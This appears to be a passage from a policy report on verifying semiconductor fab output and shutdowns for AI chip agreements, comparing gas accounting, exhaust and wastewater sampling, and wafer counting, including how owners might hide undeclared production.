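To check output, inspectors would combine gas purchase records, abatement logs and exhaust readings. Suppose an owner declares 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. The figures below are assumptions for a large fab that cleans its chambers remotely with NF3.

Inspectors first check the fab's gas accounts. The fab starts the year with 30 tonnes of NF3, buys 540, ends with 20 and returns 50 in used cylinders, so it has consumed 500 tonnes. If inspectors can weigh cylinders and check the suppliers' invoices, an error of 2 per cent in that figure seems reasonable.

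**The inspectors then need the gas used per wafer.** They observe several batches at the fab and find an average of 0.83 kilograms per wafer, with an error of 15 per cent because products differ and some gas goes into test wafers. Dividing 500 tonnes by 0.83 kilograms gives about 600,000 wafers a year. The errors in these two figures combine to about 15 per cent, so the estimate is 50,000 wafers a month, plus or minus 7,500.

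**Measuring the exhaust provides a check on the accounts.** If 2 per cent of the NF3 leaves the chambers unreacted, 10 tonnes go to the scrubbers. According to the logs, all the exhaust is connected to the scrubbers, which work 98 per cent of the time. Tests show that they destroy 95 per cent of the gas while working, so about 6.9 per cent escapes, or 0.69 tonnes. A stack measurement close to 0.69 tonnes would be consistent with the accounts.

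Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the stack reading has an error of 10 per cent, the unreacted share is 2 per cent plus or minus 0.5, and the escaping share is 6.9 per cent plus or minus 1, then the NF3 consumption calculated from the exhaust has an error of about 30 per cent. Inspectors who had only the exhaust would also have to allow for the uncertainty in gas per wafer, so their estimate would be 50,000 wafers a month, plus or minus 17,000.

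An owner who secretly bought another 100 tonnes of NF3 could process 10,000 more wafers a month. The exhaust would contain 0.83 tonnes instead of 0.69, a difference well within the error. If inspectors ignored differences of less than twice the error, they would not object until the secret supply reached about 300 tonnes, enough for 30,000 extra wafers a month.

Comparing the same fab from month to month would help, because errors in the assumed factors would mostly cancel. A lasting rise of 20 per cent might then be noticeable. But the owner could hide it by raising the scrubbers' destruction rate from 95 to 96 per cent, which would bring the release down to 0.71 tonnes. The inspectors would have to test the scrubbers regularly to catch this.

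They would also have to check how the plant calculates its figures. Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an older edition of the American rules, assumed that scrubbers destroy 88 per cent of the NF3 from chamber cleaning. An inspector who used that figure in the example would conclude that the fab had consumed only 250 tonnes and made half as many wafers as it really had.

The scrubbers' working time is another weak point. eCFR's *Calculating GHG emissions*, the current American rule, lets a plant assume that a machine installed all year ran for all 525,600 minutes. If a scrubber failed for 5,000 minutes while its machine was running, its calculated working time would be 99 per cent. But if the machine ran for only 100,000 minutes, the true figure would be 95 per cent, and the share of exhaust left untreated would be about five times the calculated share. The rule also allows the plant to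 use the actual time that gas was flowing, and a verifier should insist on that method. Where one gas supply serves several fabs, the plant has to divide the total between them, and an owner could manipulate the division to hide an undeclared production line.

Even an exact wafer count would not be enough to determine how many AI chips the fab had made. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 60 processors of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100, or about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres. Ten thousand wafers could hold 600,000 AI processors or 6.4 million phone processors, before defects, and the fab could use the same amount of gas to make either. The error in the gas accounts alone is 7,500 wafers a month, enough for as many as 450,000 AI processors. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement limits an unmonitored group of chips to the equivalent of 16 H100s.

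### Confirming a shutdown

To confirm a shutdown, inspectors only have to see the process gases stop. The times in the table are estimates based on how the equipment works.

| Trace | When it should fall after processing stops | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| NF3, SF6 and CF4 in the exhaust | Within hours | Test runs, chamber cleaning, leaks from cylinders |
| HF in the exhaust | Hours to days | Acid baths that remain full |
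| Fluoride in wastewater | Days to weeks | Water in treatment tanks, draining of acid baths |
| PFAS in wastewater | Weeks or longer | Residue in pipes, larger compounds breaking down |
| Vapour from fluorinated coolants | May not fall | Cooling loops that keep running |

An orderly closure would take longer. Wafers spend two to three months in an advanced fab, so if the owner started no new wafers but finished those in progress, gas use would fall gradually over that period. The verifier and the owner would need to agree whether the shutdown date was the day the last wafer entered the fab or the day it left.

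Findings by Jacob and colleagues give some support to the long tail for PFAS. At two of the fabs they studied, several compounds were at least seven to ten times more concentrated downstream than dilution of the patterning wastewater could explain. One possible reason is that larger PFAS were breaking down into these compounds in the pipes or the treatment plant. Residue of the larger PFAS could keep producing the same compounds after wafer production stopped, so PFAS in the drain would not prove that a fab was still running.

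Maintenance is harder to interpret because it releases the same gases as production. An owner who is allowed to keep a fab ready to restart may want to clean chambers and test machines from time to time. Inspectors could require notice of each test and compare the gas used with the number of machines involved. Short bursts of gas use on a few machines would fit maintenance, while steady use across etching, deposition and cleaning would suggest that the plant was processing wafers.

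Sampling at the stack might miss a small operation. If the example fab kept a tenth of its production going, the NF3 in the stack would fall from 40 parts per billion to 4, which may be too little for the instrument to measure. Upstream of the scrubbers, inspectors would find 20 times as much NF3 in a much smaller flow, so its concentration would be far higher. Better still, they could have the NF3 and etching gases removed, then close and seal the supply valves. A broken seal or a new delivery would be clearer evidence than a faint reading. The owner could still run the fans and cooling loops.

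### Trade secrets and control of the samples

Fab owners have good reasons to resist sampling. Gas use by type of machine reveals something about a company's recipes, and wastewater contains traces of its patterning chemicals. A laboratory that searched as widely as Jacob and colleagues did might identify resists that a competitor would like to copy. Regulators have faced similar worries. Federal Register's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2013) combined changes to the reporting rules for electronics makers with decisions on which of their data should stay confidential.

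To protect recipes, the parties could agree on a list of compounds and have the laboratory report only whether each exceeded a threshold. This would make unexpected findings less likely, like the particles that exposed Iran's false account of the Kalaye workshop. The compromise is easier for gas accounts, because inspectors need only totals, not the recipe for each step.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing. These measures are meant to show that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, but they could also suit output checks. Baker is fairly optimistic that states would accept inspectors near sensitive equipment, since they did so under nuclear agreements. Chip companies may be harder to persuade, because much of the secret information is valuable to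 competitors as well as to governments.

Sampling methods also have to prevent cheating. Jacob and colleagues took most of their samples by filling bottles on the spot. At the third fab, they used equipment that collected water over time, which they thought might explain why they found two compounds in the patterning drain there but not at the other two fabs. Droz and colleagues warn that single samples can be unrepresentative when concentrations change quickly. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could hold back a tank of wastewater or dilute it, so a verifier would need a sealed sampler that ran continuously and recorded the flow.

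The IAEA's system of duplicate, archived and blind control samples would work here with few changes, although the fab's owner would probably want a sealed portion too. Sampling for PFAS requires extra care because many everyday materials contain them. Inspectors could not rely on archived samples in the same way when monitoring exhaust, so they would have to seal the monitors, calibrate them with their own gas cylinders and make sure no exhaust bypassed them.

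### Counting machines and wafers instead

Wafers are much easier to count than molecules. Fabs normally move them in closed carriers that hold 25 each, so 50,000 wafers a month fill 2,000 carriers, or about 66 a day. Cameras or inspectors at the exits could count the carriers with almost no error. Wafers also usually carry identification marks that the fab's machines read during processing, and inspectors could compare the machines' records with the number of blank wafers delivered.

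Wasil and colleagues propose inspections to determine how many chips a fab makes and what kind they are. While counting, inspectors could also pick finished wafers at random and examine the circuits. Gas and water samples cannot replace this examination. Scher and Thiergart propose that companies then document each transfer and storage of components along the supply chain.

| Method | Is the fab running? | How many wafers? | Main weakness |
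|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater | Fairly good after some weeks | Poor | Treatment varies, residue persists |
| HF in air at the fence | Fair for an isolated fab | Poor | Wind and neighbouring plants |
| Surface swipes | Poor | None | Residue has no clear date |
| Exhaust monitors | Good | Within about 35% | Abatement and the gas used per wafer |
| Gas accounts | Good | Within about 15% | Secret deliveries, changes in products |
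| Counting machines | Poor | Upper limit only | Machines may be idle |
| Counting wafers | Very good | Nearly exact | Undeclared exits or production lines |

Gas accounts can help with the last weakness. If cameras at the declared exits counted 50,000 wafers a month but the fab consumed enough gas for 80,000, the inspectors would have good reason to search for another production line or another door. To avoid this, the owner would have to hide gas deliveries, scrubber sludge and exhaust as well as the wafers. However, gas accounts would not reveal a discrepancy as small as 5,000 wafers.
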